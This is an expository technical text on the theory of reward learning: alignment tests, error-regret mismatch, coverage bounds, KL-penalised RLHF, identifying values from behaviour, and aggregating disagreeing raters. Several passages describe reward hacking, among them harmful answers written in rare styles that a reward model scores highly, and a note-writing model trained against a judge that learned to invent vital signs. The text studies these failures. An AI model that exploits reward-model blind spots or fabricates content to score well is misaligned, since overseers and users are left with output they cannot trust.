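How far a uniform bound can be trusted depends on the evidence that the error is small everywhere. Brown and colleagues describe a test that would establish this with just two specially built environments. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, people value a certain state at 0.70, and the permitted error is 0.05. In the first environment, the robot can either stay in that state forever or take a gamble with a 65% chance of the best state and a 35% chance of the worst. The robot should stay. In the second environment, the chance of the best state is 75%, and the robot should gamble. A robot that valued the state at only 0.60 would gamble in both environments and so fail the first test. Passing both tests in every state shows that the learned reward is within 0.05 of the true one everywhere.

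The tester must know the true value of every state, be able to build environments at will, and see the robot's choice in every state. The test also assumes that the robot optimises its learned reward perfectly. The number of environments stays at two, but the number of choices to inspect grows with the number of states. Without access to the full policy, the tester can only watch what the robot does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can establish exact alignment, because a policy that sometimes acts at random may happen to choose well every time. For example, a robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a bad choice on each visit to a state has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 checks there.

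A learned reward is far easier to test under assumptions about its form. If the reward is a weighted sum of 20 features that the tester also knows, the tester can work out its value in every state from 20 well-chosen queries. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from a simulated person's preferences, and the best tests judged alignment with 100% accuracy, in one case with only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72%. The mathematics also doesn't show whether the list of features leaves out something people care about, which would make the objective's scope too narrow.

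Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if a person inspects log(1/ν)/δ random sequences produced by a policy and finds no catastrophe, then with confidence 1 − ν the policy's chance of catastrophe is at most δ. About 300 clean sequences give 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, and about 3 million give the same confidence for one in a million. This guarantee covers one trained policy in its simulator, whereas the (ε, δ) definition covers every policy that scores nearly as well. It also assumes that the person can recognise a catastrophe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a chatbot that makes people happier by gradually lowering their intelligence, which a person reading the conversations might never notice.

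A reward model that scores text has too many possible replies to check them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word replies, and the model assigns a score to every one, although most are nonsense. Checking one reply also doesn't show whether the model scores similar replies correctly, since adding the word "not" can turn good advice into dangerous advice. Developers therefore test reward models on samples, which let them estimate the average error but not the largest.

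## If the error is small only on average, how much can be lost?

Training a reward model lowers its average error, but people can still lose a lot when that error is tiny. Scorer B has an average error of 0.001, all of it from one worthless reply that it scores at 1. No other reply scores above 0.9, so a policy that always picks the top-scoring reply picks the worthless one, and people get a reply worth 0 when they could have had one worth 0.9.

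If B had been wrong by at most 0.001 on every reply, the loss could not have exceeded 0.002, but the actual loss is 450 times that limit. The reference policy gives the worthless reply once in 1,000 attempts, so the mistake has a weight of only 1/1,000 in the average error, whereas the optimised policy gives that reply every time.

### Low error with high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) say a reward model has an *error-regret mismatch* if its error on the data distribution is low but a policy that is optimal for it has large regret. The main cause is distribution shift. In ordinary supervised learning, test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, so low error on enough training data predicts low error later. Training a policy against a reward model changes the distribution, because the policy moves towards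 whatever scores well, including cases that were rare in the data.

In a LessWrong summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data contain many such requests, and the reward model learns to score refusals highly and harmful answers low. But a harmful answer can be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. That style almost never appears in the data, so the reward model can score harmful answers in that style highly while adding almost nothing to the training error, and the policy may then learn to use it.

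Fluri and colleagues define what it means for data to be safe. They measure the reward model's error as its average gap from the true reward, divided by the range of the true reward. They divide regret by the gap between the best and worst policies, so that it runs from 0 to 1. A data distribution is *safe* for an error ε and a regret L if every reward model with average error at most ε leads to a regret below L, whichever of its optimal policies the system finds. A single reward model that fails this condition makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

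### How low an average error is low enough?

The positive theorem is that if every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data, then for any L above zero, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe.

When the system picks one reply, its regret can't exceed the error on the best reply plus the error on the chosen one. If a reply makes up a share p of the data, an average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/p on that reply. Both errors count toward the same average, so if the rarest reply has a share m, regret is at most ε/m. For scorer B, ε and m are both 0.001, so the limit is 1, and the actual regret is 0.9.

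For sequential problems, Fluri and colleagues prove that a distribution is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × m × L

Here R is the true reward, J is the true value of a policy, and m is the share of the rarest combination of state and action. The paper also shows that no proof could raise this threshold by more than a factor of √2.

For a choice among replies to one prompt, the terms in γ and the two ranges cancel, leaving mL/√2. With 1,000 equally common replies, keeping the loss below a tenth of the range requires an average error below 0.00007, which is demanding but possible. With the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word replies from the earlier example, even if all were sampled equally often, the average error would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰¹, which developers could not achieve or even measure.

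### The same error on different data

Under the negative theorem, for a fixed bound ε on the average error, the data are unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and everything it does makes up less than a fraction ε of the data. The proof uses a reward model that gives the highest possible reward to everything this policy does and is correct everywhere else. The model's average error is below ε because its mistakes are confined to that small fraction of the data, but the bad policy is optimal under it.

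One such mistake is enough to keep the warehouse robot from working. Suppose the robot starts in the corridor with a working door, and only 1 in 10,000 of the recorded steps shows a robot waiting there. If the learned objective's only error is to give 1 point for each step of waiting there, its average error over the recorded steps is 0.0001. But under that objective, waiting forever scores 10 and going in to pack scores 9, so the robot never goes in and people lose all 9 points.

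The two theorems are compatible because they take the data and the error in opposite orders. In the positive theorem, ε can depend on the data, so for each distribution that covers everything, some error is small enough. The negative theorem starts with a fixed error and shows that there is a distribution for which it is too large. A developer who reports only a test error of 1% therefore hasn't shown whether that is small enough for their data distribution.

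In some environments, no data distribution makes a given average error safe. Suppose 100 replies each lose at least half the available value. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one of them has a share of 1% or less, however the developers choose their sample. A reward model that overrates only that reply has an average error of at most 0.01 and still leads the policy to choose it. More generally, if there are 1/ε bad policies and no two share a state-action pair, every data distribution is unsafe for error ε. Lukas Fluri argues that this condition is not unusual for chatbots, since each harmful style of answer can count as a separate bad policy.

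Fluri and colleagues also find an exact test for safety when the system optimises without a penalty. The data are safe if every change to the reward that would make a bad policy optimal produces an average error above ε on those data. For the worthless reply in the 1,000, the smallest such error is 0.0009, because the change must close a gap of 0.9 on a reply with a share of 0.001. These conditions are linear in the shares, so a computer can check them in toy problems. But the check requires the environment's dynamics and the true reward, which a developer who needs to learn a reward doesn't have.

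### What a penalty changes

Fluri and colleagues also prove a positive theorem for training with the KL penalty used in RLHF. If the data cover everything and the reference policy is not already the best one under the true reward and the penalty together, a small enough average error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, though the theorem doesn't show how much less.

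The matching negative theorem concerns the worst deterministic policy. Without a penalty, the data are unsafe if they give that policy's behaviour a share below ε. With a penalty, they are unsafe if that share is at most ε/(1 + C), where C is a finite number that depends on the environment, the penalty and the regret in question. The theorem therefore requires the dangerous behaviour to be rarer when there is a penalty, but the data are still unsafe if it is rare enough.

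Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless reply once in a million times, and the KL penalty has weight 0.1. For training to raise that reply's probability to 99%, its score must exceed all the others by about 1.84. If the best other reply scores 0.9, the worthless one must score about 2.74, and this scoring mistake adds less than 0.000003 to the average error. If the reply is 1,000 times rarer, the required score rises only to about 3.43, while the mistake's contribution to the average falls about 800-fold. This happens because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the reply's rarity, while the mistake's weight in the average shrinks in direct proportion to that rarity.

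In this calculation, the reward model can give scores above the true maximum of 1. If developers clip its scores to the true range, a strong enough penalty can keep a very rare reply rare. The result therefore depends on the form of the reward model as well as on the data.

### Coverage turns an average into a bound

*Coverage* describes how well the data include the cases that the optimised policy will reach, and it can fall anywhere between "every reply is common" and "anything may happen". Huang and colleagues measure it for a policy π by averaging the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over the replies y that π gives, where π_ref is the reference policy. This average, C, equals 1 if the two policies are the same. If π always gives one reply that the reference policy gives with probability p, then C is 1/p.

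The usefulness of C comes from a standard inequality:

average error under π ≤ √(C × mean squared error under π_ref)

The three-line proof for uniform error then works with one change. Regret is at most the average error under the best policy plus the average error under the chosen one, and the inequality now bounds each of these averages. A policy that picks evenly among 500 of the 1,000 replies has C = 2. Scorer B's mean squared error is 0.001, so the average error under this policy is at most 0.045. A policy that always picks the reply that B scores highest has C = 1,000, which raises the bound to 1, equal to the actual error on that reply.

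The bound requires data that cover two policies. Developers can look for data that include good replies, but they can't know in advance which bad replies an imperfect reward model will give high scores to. Lee and colleagues therefore use the largest estimation error over a set of candidate actions to bound the regret of a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action. The set has to contain both the truly best action and the one with the highest fitted score.

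Poor coverage of the good replies also limits what any algorithm can do. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing a reply, and any coverage value C from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a case in which the method loses at least a quarter of √(C × mean squared error) compared with a policy whose coverage is no worse than C. With C = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the loss is at least 0.025. A better algorithm can't avoid this loss in every case, because the reward model doesn't contain the information it would need.

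Assumptions about the form of the reward can greatly improve coverage. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) considers a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. The data then have to cover every direction in the space of features, rather than every reply, and a well-designed sample can do this with a squared coverage coefficient of about d. The squared error on any single reply is at most that coefficient times the mean squared error. With 20 features, a coefficient of 20 and a typical error of 0.01, the error on any reply is at most about 0.045. This limit holds for every reply, so the 2ε bound applies even if there are 10⁴⁰⁰ replies. But both the learned and the true reward must be weighted sums of those same features. If the true reward is not, there is a different error that more data of the same kind may never remove.

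Staying close to the reference policy can also help. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes that penalised training needs coverage only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, and that this local requirement is never harder to meet than the global one. The local requirement can still be hard to meet. For example, suppose a policy gives one reply 10% of the time that the reference policy gives once in 100 million times, and otherwise copies the reference policy. Its KL divergence is only about 1.5, even though it gives that reply 10 million times as often.

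### A bound for penalised training

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that combines these quantities. It applies to a common practice in which developers correct a cheap automatic judge using expert labels for the few outputs they can afford to label, then train against the corrected judge.

Let π be the model before training, h the true objective, r the corrected judge and ρ the distribution from which developers draw the outputs to label. The paper idealises training as reaching exactly the policy π_r, which multiplies each output's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β is the *inverse temperature*, the reciprocal of the penalty weight, so a larger β means harder optimisation. (Lambert uses the same letter for the penalty weight itself.) Training on the true objective would give π_h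 instead. The theorem is:

regret ≤ (β/2) × K × Var_ρ(h − r)

The last factor is the variance of the judge's error on the labelled distribution, because an error that is the same for every output has no effect. The *coverage factor* K depends on the policies that training would produce as the reward changes gradually from r to h. It is the largest ratio, over all these policies and all outputs, of the probability that a policy gives an output to that output's probability under ρ.

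The proof follows the same path. The regret equals β times a weighted sum of the error's variance under each stage's policy, with weights that add up to one half. None of these policies gives any output more than K times as often as ρ does, so each variance is at most K times the variance under ρ.

Regret here compares π_r with π_h on true value minus the KL penalty, so it doesn't count the value that even π_h loses by staying near the original model. The theorem holds for any judge and any way of correcting it, as long as ρ includes every output the original model can produce.

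Take a case adapted from the paper's own simplified model. A good output has a true value of 0, and the model produces it 99.9% of the time. A bad output makes up the other 0.1% and has a true value of −1. The judge scores the good one correctly but gives the bad one a score of 1. If developers draw labels from the model itself and leave the judge as it is, the variance of its error is about 0.004 at every β. The other quantities change a great deal:

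| β | Bad output after training | Coverage factor K | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 129 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 957 | 19 | 1.6 |

At β = 1 the bound is informative and fairly tight. At β = 10 the bound is 19, but no policy could have a regret above about 1.7, so the bound is uninformative. The judge and its measured error are the same in every row, and only the policy changes. At β = 10 the policy nearly always produces an output that the labels almost never include.

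Now suppose that people label the two outputs equally often. No policy can give either output more than twice as often as it appears in the sample, so K is at most 2 at any β. The measured variance of the uncorrected judge's error rises to 1, because the mistake now shows up in the sample. If the labels then reduce the typical error to 0.01, the bound at β = 10 is 0.001.

Developers don't know in advance which rare outputs to label. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider every reward within a certain distance of the current judge. For each output, they take the highest probability that training on any of these rewards would give it, then rescale these probabilities so they add up to 1. They call the result the *envelope* and prove that it has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any sampling distribution. This part assumes that the true objective lies within the chosen distance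 of the judge. They acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this.

### Are the bad distributions realistic?

Fluri and colleagues also prove a theorem about standard RLHF, with Bradley–Terry choices between replies drawn from the reference policy and a KL penalty, so their results are not limited to data distributions chosen to cause trouble. The theorem requires only that the reference policy gives every reply some probability and that, for every prompt, it gives at least one bad reply a low enough probability. The data are then unsafe, whatever mix of prompts the developers use.

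Language models probably meet this condition. For any prompt, a model concentrates its probability on a tiny fraction of the possible replies, and many of the rest are bad, so the kind of data this theorem assumes is ordinary.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a reward model can have low error and still give its highest score to disastrous behaviour, but they don't prove that training would produce such a model. In his summary, Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does much better than worst-case theory predicts. He adds that it remains unclear how far these failures explain the errors seen in practice, such as *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. He calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

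The experiments by Dandapanthula and colleagues bear on this gap because nobody constructed the judge's mistakes reply by reply. In one experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a second model, the judge, scored each note for completeness on nine items, including vital signs. The judge gave credit for vital signs that the first model had made up. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the judge gave full marks to a note that recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures.

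Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers labelled eight notes, used them to rewrite the judge's instructions, and trained the writer against the new judge. When the eight notes came from the original model, the share with three or more invented vital signs was 0.5% after 32 training updates, 15.1% after 64 and 19.8% after 128. Overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the original judge's completeness score rose. When the eight notes came from the envelope, the share after 128 updates was 1.0% and quality was 0.658.

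These numbers are rough. The ratings treated as true came from another language model instead of physicians, and there were only three runs of each kind, so the 95% interval for the 19.8% figure is 4.7% to 42.2%. An earlier single run with different models showed a similar pattern, with 17.4% of notes badly fabricated after labelling the original model's notes and 0.2% after labelling notes from the envelope.

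The other experiment is more artificial but allows exact calculation. A model answered 58 trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only between the right answer and the user's. It had a short factual text to help it and was wrong 3.1% of the time. The researchers instructed a judge to reward agreement with the user, then calculated the effect of optimising against that judge. The error rate rose to 6.4% at β = 1, 37.7% at β = 4 and 89.5% at β = 8, although the judge's error on the model's original answers was the same throughout.

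Labels from the original model helped little. At β = 4, the error rate was still 33.5% after 256 labels, because 97% of them went to right answers, where the judge needed no correction. With 256 labels from the envelope, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model. The ratio of roughly 30 is close to what the paper's theory predicts for mistakes that make up 3% of the data.

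A simpler remedy often works as well. Developers can train a model against the uncorrected judge, label some of its outputs, correct the judge and start again, much like the common practice of collecting new feedback on the latest model. In the clinical experiment, after 64 updates, this left 1 badly fabricated note out of 192, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for labels from the original model. The simpler remedy fails when the judge overrates several bad outputs by different amounts. In a simulation with four such outputs, the optimised model concentrated on the most overrated one, so 64 labels corrected that mistake but left nearly all the regret. With 64 labels from the envelope, almost all of the regret was removed.

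## Is there an error that more data cannot remove?

In the clinical-notes experiment, labels in the right places removed most of the loss, but the researchers treated those labels as the truth. Labels from real people may be wrong in the same way every time, or correct but open to more than one reading, and in those cases more labels of the same kind may not help.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* writes its three-part split of a trained system's error as a sum. Let L(f) be the error of a function f over all the cases it will meet. Training produces f̂, while f_data is the function in the model's class that best fits the data, f_class is the best in the class over all cases, and f* is the best function of any kind. Then:

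L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L(f_data)] + [L(f_data) − L(f_class)] + [L(f_class) − L(f*)]

The first bracket comes from imperfect optimisation, and more computing shrinks it. The paper takes it to be at least zero, but it can be negative, because stopping training early sometimes improves results on new cases. The second is sampling error, which shrinks with more data if the data come from the same distribution as the cases that matter. The third does not change with more data or computing, and only a richer class of functions reduces it.

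All three brackets measure distance from the training target, so their sum leaves out any gap between that target and what people want. The limits of the model class and the gap between feedback and values are therefore the two sources of error that may remain even with unlimited data.

### When no candidate function is right

Lee and colleagues prove how much regret a limited class can force on any learner, even one that may choose policies no function in the class would recommend. Let e be the root-mean-square gap between the true reward and the best function in the class, C the coverage value, R the top of the reward scale, |F| the number of functions in the class and N the number of ratings. For every N there is a problem on which the learner's expected regret is at least

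e√C/(4√2) + (R/48) × √(C log₂|F| / N)

The theorem requires C to be at least 2, e² to be at most R²/(32C), and N to be at least C log₂|F|.

When R = 1, C = 100, e = 0.01 and the class has 1,024 functions, the sampling part of the bound falls from 0.0066 with 10,000 ratings to 0.0007 with a million. The other part stays at 0.018.

The problem in the proof changes as the number of ratings N grows, so the bound does not establish a permanent floor for any one problem. Each version contains a group of prompts on which every function in the class scores two replies equally, although one is better by 0.14. The learner must use thumbs-up ratings to work out which is better, separately for each prompt. The rarer reply earns a thumbs-up 64% of the time if it is better and 36% if it is worse. With 10,000 ratings there are 43 such prompts, and with a million there are 4,300, so the learner always gets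 about one rating of the rarer reply per prompt. If the number of prompts stayed at 43, a million ratings would include about 116 of the rarer reply for each prompt. A learner that ignored the class and counted those ratings would then choose correctly at least 99% of the time.

Lee and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a finite-sample result, not an impossibility result for any fixed problem. It still matters for chat assistants because users keep writing prompts that no one has rated. The floor is also within the 2ε bound given by the uniform error. The class is wrong by 0.14 on the rarer replies in this group, so that bound allows a loss of up to 0.28.

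A method can keep failing on a fixed problem however much data it gets, even when the data contain the answer. Lee and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts and two replies. Reply A is better than reply B by 0.125 on both prompts, but one prompt adds 0.75 to the reward of any reply. A makes up a quarter of the data on that prompt and three quarters on the other. A's average rating is therefore 0.3125, lower than B's 0.5625.

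The learner must choose between two scoring functions, neither of which can depend on the prompt. The first gives reply A 0.125 and reply B 0, which is the correct difference between them. The second gives each reply its average rating. Fitting the ratings directly favours the second function, because its mean squared error is 0.105 and the first's is 0.281. The system then picks B on every prompt and loses 0.125 each time. More data make the wrong choice of function more likely, and after 100 sampled prompts its probability is above 99.98%.

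Comparing A with B within each prompt cancels the 0.75, since both replies receive it. If every sampled prompt has at least two rated replies, the chance that this method fails after n prompts is at most (5/8)ⁿ. It therefore makes sense to check whether another method would remove a persistent error before attributing it to the data.

### Two worlds with the same feedback

No method can tell which of two value functions is true if the feedback would be the same under either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables more, or she may prefer ice cream but think vegetables are healthier. If she likes vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she is worried about her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

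Suppose the right response is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0.2. The assistant has watched her make the same choice a million times, but she would have made the same choices in either world, so it must respond the same way in both. If it cooks vegetables with probability q, its expected loss is 0.8(1 − q) in the world where she likes them and 0.8q in the other. The two losses add to 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more.

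In general, suppose two worlds produce feedback with the same distribution, and any policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to at least γ. A learner's output depends only on the feedback and perhaps some random numbers, so it chooses its policy in the same way in both worlds. Its expected regrets therefore also add up to at least γ, and the larger is at least γ/2. This bound holds however much feedback the learner gets and however well it chooses its questions, as long as every permitted question gets the same answers in both worlds.

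Even if each world's best policy does badly in the other world, a compromise may do well in both. If Alice would value some third dish at 0.9 in either world, the assistant could serve that and never lose more than 0.1. The floor also applies to the worst-case loss, not the average. If 90% of people who choose like Alice do so for the taste, cooking vegetables loses only 0.08 on average. The floor disappears if the assistant can offer her vegetables or healthy ice cream and see which she takes.

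Alice is one person with settled tastes, so none of this depends on disagreement between people.

### Values or irrationality?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) apply this kind of reasoning to everything a person does. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume the learner knows the environment and can already predict every action the person will take, so it would learn nothing from further observation.

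Even this learner can't work out the reward. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward into that behaviour, for example one that produces the behaviour whatever the reward. A person who packs orders all day may want orders packed and be good at getting what they want, or they may hate packed orders and always choose the worst action for their own goals.

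No policy can do well under both a reward function R and its negative, −R. A policy's value under −R is minus its value under R, so its regrets under the two add up to the gap in value between the best and worst policies. The warehouse robot can earn from 0 to 10 points, so if the learner can't tell R from −R, it may lose at least 5 whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that also implies that, for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

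A preference for simple explanations does not resolve this ambiguity, as it does in many learning problems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Turning a planner and reward into their opposites takes only a few extra instructions, so the explanations using R and −R are almost equally long. Other short explanations are degenerate. In one, the person has no preferences and just behaves this way. In another, the person gets a point for doing whatever they do.

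A realistic explanation is probably much longer. It would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, as is the choice of a "reasonable" programming language in which to measure it. The degenerate explanations also differ in how much harm they do. A system that rewards whatever the person does will copy the person, so its only losses are those from the person's own mistakes. The reversed reward is the dangerous one, and preferring simpler explanations does almost nothing to rule it out.

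Armstrong and Mindermann call this "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. A common one in machine learning is noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones. It rules out the possibility that a person always works against their own goals. But it also treats a repeated mistake as a preference, even though someone who keeps failing at an achievable goal may not want to fail.

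### Noise or bias?

The difference between random and systematic mistakes affects a bound in Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper with the subtitle "Why the Gap Always Wins". A share α of prompts are "hard", and two possible worlds have different true rewards only on those prompts. Labels on hard prompts carry a small bias ε, and labels on all other prompts are coin flips. Let γ be the value lost by using the wrong world's best policy. After n queries, the bound says that any learner's worst-case regret is at least

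(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

This lower bound falls towards zero as n grows, which conflicts with the subtitle. With 1% of prompts hard and ε = 0.05, the exponential factor is 0.82 after 1,000 queries, 0.13 after 10,000 and about two billionths after 100,000. At 10,000 queries, the guaranteed loss is only about 3% of γ.

Gaikwad also proves an upper bound for a learner that can tell which prompts are hard. The learner takes a majority vote of the labels on those prompts and adopts the best policy for the world the vote indicates. To reduce the loss to a tenth of γ, it needs about 46,000 prompts on average, of which about 460 are hard.

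However, the paper's rule for the labels does not fit these results. The following check is not Gaikwad's. Under the rule as stated, a label on a hard prompt favours the truly better reply with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. The better reply also changes between the worlds. Suppose it is A in the first world and B in the second, and ε = 0.05. Labels in the first world then favour A 55% of the time. Labels in the second favour B 45% of the time, so they also favour A 55% of the time.

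Read literally, the rule makes the labels identical in both worlds, so the two-world argument applies, and worst-case regret never falls below γ/2 if the wrong policy has the same regret in both worlds. Gaikwad's lower bound is still true but much too weak, and the upper bound fails. A majority vote picks A in both worlds, and identifying the hard prompts doesn't help a learner that has no information about which way the labels are biased.

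Gaikwad's proofs need labels that favour A 55% of the time in a world where A is better and 45% of the time in a world where B is better. The better reply wins 55% of comparisons in both worlds, so the raters are noisy but not biased against the truth, and enough labels will average out the noise. The paper therefore can't get both a permanent error floor and a working majority vote from the same labels.

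A second source of feedback would remove the error floor under the literal rule. Suppose experts judge hard prompts independently and choose the better reply 80% of the time in either world. The inequality that Gaikwad uses for the majority vote shows that 13 expert labels are enough to bring the chance of choosing the wrong world below 10%, which no number of the original labels could do.

### Means treated as ends

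To infer people's values from their choices, a learner needs a model of how people choose, but some errors in that model are harmless. If people are noisier than the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, so that every score difference has half the expected effect on their choices, the scores fitted to unlimited data will be halved, which changes only their scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* determines, for the standard models of behaviour, how far a person can depart from the model before the inferred reward is wrong.

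A more harmful mistake is to assume that people judge a step only by its immediate reward, when they also consider what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how much harm this can do in an example with three states, which can be pictured as a delivery robot. The robot waits for orders and gets one on 1% of steps. It must then recharge, which loses it 1 point, and can deliver on the next step for 100 points before it goes back to waiting. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. The worst the robot can do is stay at the charger forever and lose 1 point per step.

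Suppose the learned objective gives the correct points for waiting and delivering but gives 1 point for recharging instead of −1. Under this objective, a delivery cycle earns 101 points in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step. Staying at the charger earns 1 per step, so the robot stays there. The error is only 2 points on a scale from −1 to 100, but it makes the robot follow the worst policy instead of the best.

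The paper's general result concerns learned rewards that mix the true reward with *value*, which here measures how good a state is once its likely consequences are counted. If value always makes up at least some fixed share of the mixture, however small, the robot behaves as badly as possible once deliveries are rare enough and worth enough. In the example above, a 3% share is sufficient.

Standard reward learning can produce a much worse result than a 3% mixture. The paper considers people who compare two possible next steps from the same state and judge each by the value of the state it leads to. With unlimited data, a learner that treats these judgements as immediate rewards will learn the value function as its reward. In the example, waiting scores 0, recharging about 97 and delivering about 99. The robot then stays at the charger for 97 points a step, and more comparisons only increase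 the learner's confidence in those scores.

According to the paper, the problem arises only when a rewarding state is hard to revisit and a costly but useful one is easy to revisit. The paper finds a similar pattern in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in which a program learned to play the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a learned reward. To finish the level, the program had to cross a ladder and collect a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that its definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real settings.

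Unlike Alice's choices, these comparisons contain enough information to recover the true rewards. If the learner models people as judging by value, it can subtract from each state's value the best expected value one step later. This gives about −0.97 for waiting, −1.97 for recharging and 99.03 for delivering. Adding 0.97 to each gives the true rewards of 0, −1 and 100. The persistent error therefore comes entirely from the wrong model of how people choose.

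### Asking a different question

This correction assumes that people know how the environment works and plan well in it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give an example in which they don't. A robot can press one of two switches and then can do nothing more. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor mistakes each switch for the other. The paper concludes that no reward function can both seem right to the supervisor and bring the robot to the safe state. The supervisor will accept only a reward that favours the switch they believe is safe, and maximising that reward leads the robot to the unsafe state.

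The example depends on rewarding the act of pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would seem right to the supervisor and would lead a robot that knew the wiring to press the correct switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan's remedy also focuses on outcomes. They want the robot to infer which states people expect it to reach or avoid, because those expectations still apply when people are wrong about how to meet them.

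Comparisons can separate means from ends in a similar way. In the choice model from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the appeal of a step is the reward of the state where it starts plus the value of the state where it ends. A choice between two steps that start in the same state reveals only value, because the starting rewards cancel. A choice between two steps that end in the same state reveals only reward, because the values cancel, along with any mistaken beliefs they contain. For example, people who compare a step spent waiting with a step spent recharging, where both end at the charger, will prefer waiting, which shows that they don't value recharging for its own sake. Using both kinds of comparison would, in principle, identify the true reward up to a constant, provided people choose in this way.

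Even when no better question is available, a modest assumption can limit the loss. Suppose raters respond to the true value of a reply plus a bonus, between 0 and B, for something irrelevant such as a confident tone. Unlimited comparisons then reveal the sum of value and bonus. The reply with the highest sum is at most B worse than the best one, because the bonus can't make up a larger difference.

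No learner can guarantee a loss below B/2 from these comparisons. Suppose two replies have equal sums of true quality and bonus. In one world the first is truly better by B and the second gets the full bonus, while in the other world their roles are reversed. The feedback is identical in both worlds, so the learner's regrets in the two add up to B, and at least one of them is B/2 or more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the remaining error may be tolerable if B is 0.05 but probably isn't if B is 0.5. Developers can't determine B from the comparisons, so they have to estimate it another way, for example by having experts check replies that differ only in tone.

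## Does disagreement between people set a floor?

The results so far assume a single true objective. When people want different things, someone has to decide how to combine their preferences before regret can be measured. Most of the theory uses average welfare. Each person has a utility from 0 to 1 for each reply, and the reply's true value is the mean of these utilities over the population.

Suppose 60% of people choose reply A over reply B and 40% choose B. The choices show which reply each person prefers but not how strongly. If each person in the majority values A 0.1 above B, and each person in the minority values B 0.9 above A, then B is better on average by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. If instead the majority values A 0.9 above B and the minority values B 0.1 above A, then A is better on average by 0.50.

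Both populations make the same choices, so the two-world argument applies. A system that always gives A can lose 0.30, and one that always gives B can lose 0.50. A system that gives A with probability q has an expected loss of 0.30q if the minority cares more and 0.50(1 − q) if the majority does. Both are about 0.19 at q = 0.625, and no other way of choosing guarantees a smaller expected loss. More raters don't help, because a million people would split 60–40 just as a thousand did.

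Every rater here chooses the reply that is better for them, so more careful raters wouldn't lower the floor either. The floor disappears if the system can identify who is asking and give each person the reply they prefer, but it remains when one answer has to serve everyone, as with a rule about which requests a chatbot refuses.

### How standard training adds up the choices

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) pointed out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to people with differing preferences behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule, rather than estimating average welfare. Here, a reply's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn competitor.

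*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* proves that fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by their actual average win rate, assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Fitting adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a reply with a higher score also has a higher actual average win rate.

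This makes the winner depend on which other replies are in the sample. Suppose reply C is a copy of B with a typo. Everyone prefers B to C, the 60% still put A first, and the 40% put A last. A wins 60% of its comparisons with either competitor. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although without C it would have scored A above B. Because the 40% rank C between B and A, the Borda count treats their preference for B over A as stronger. This gives the better answer if the minority does care more, but the typo is no evidence that it does.

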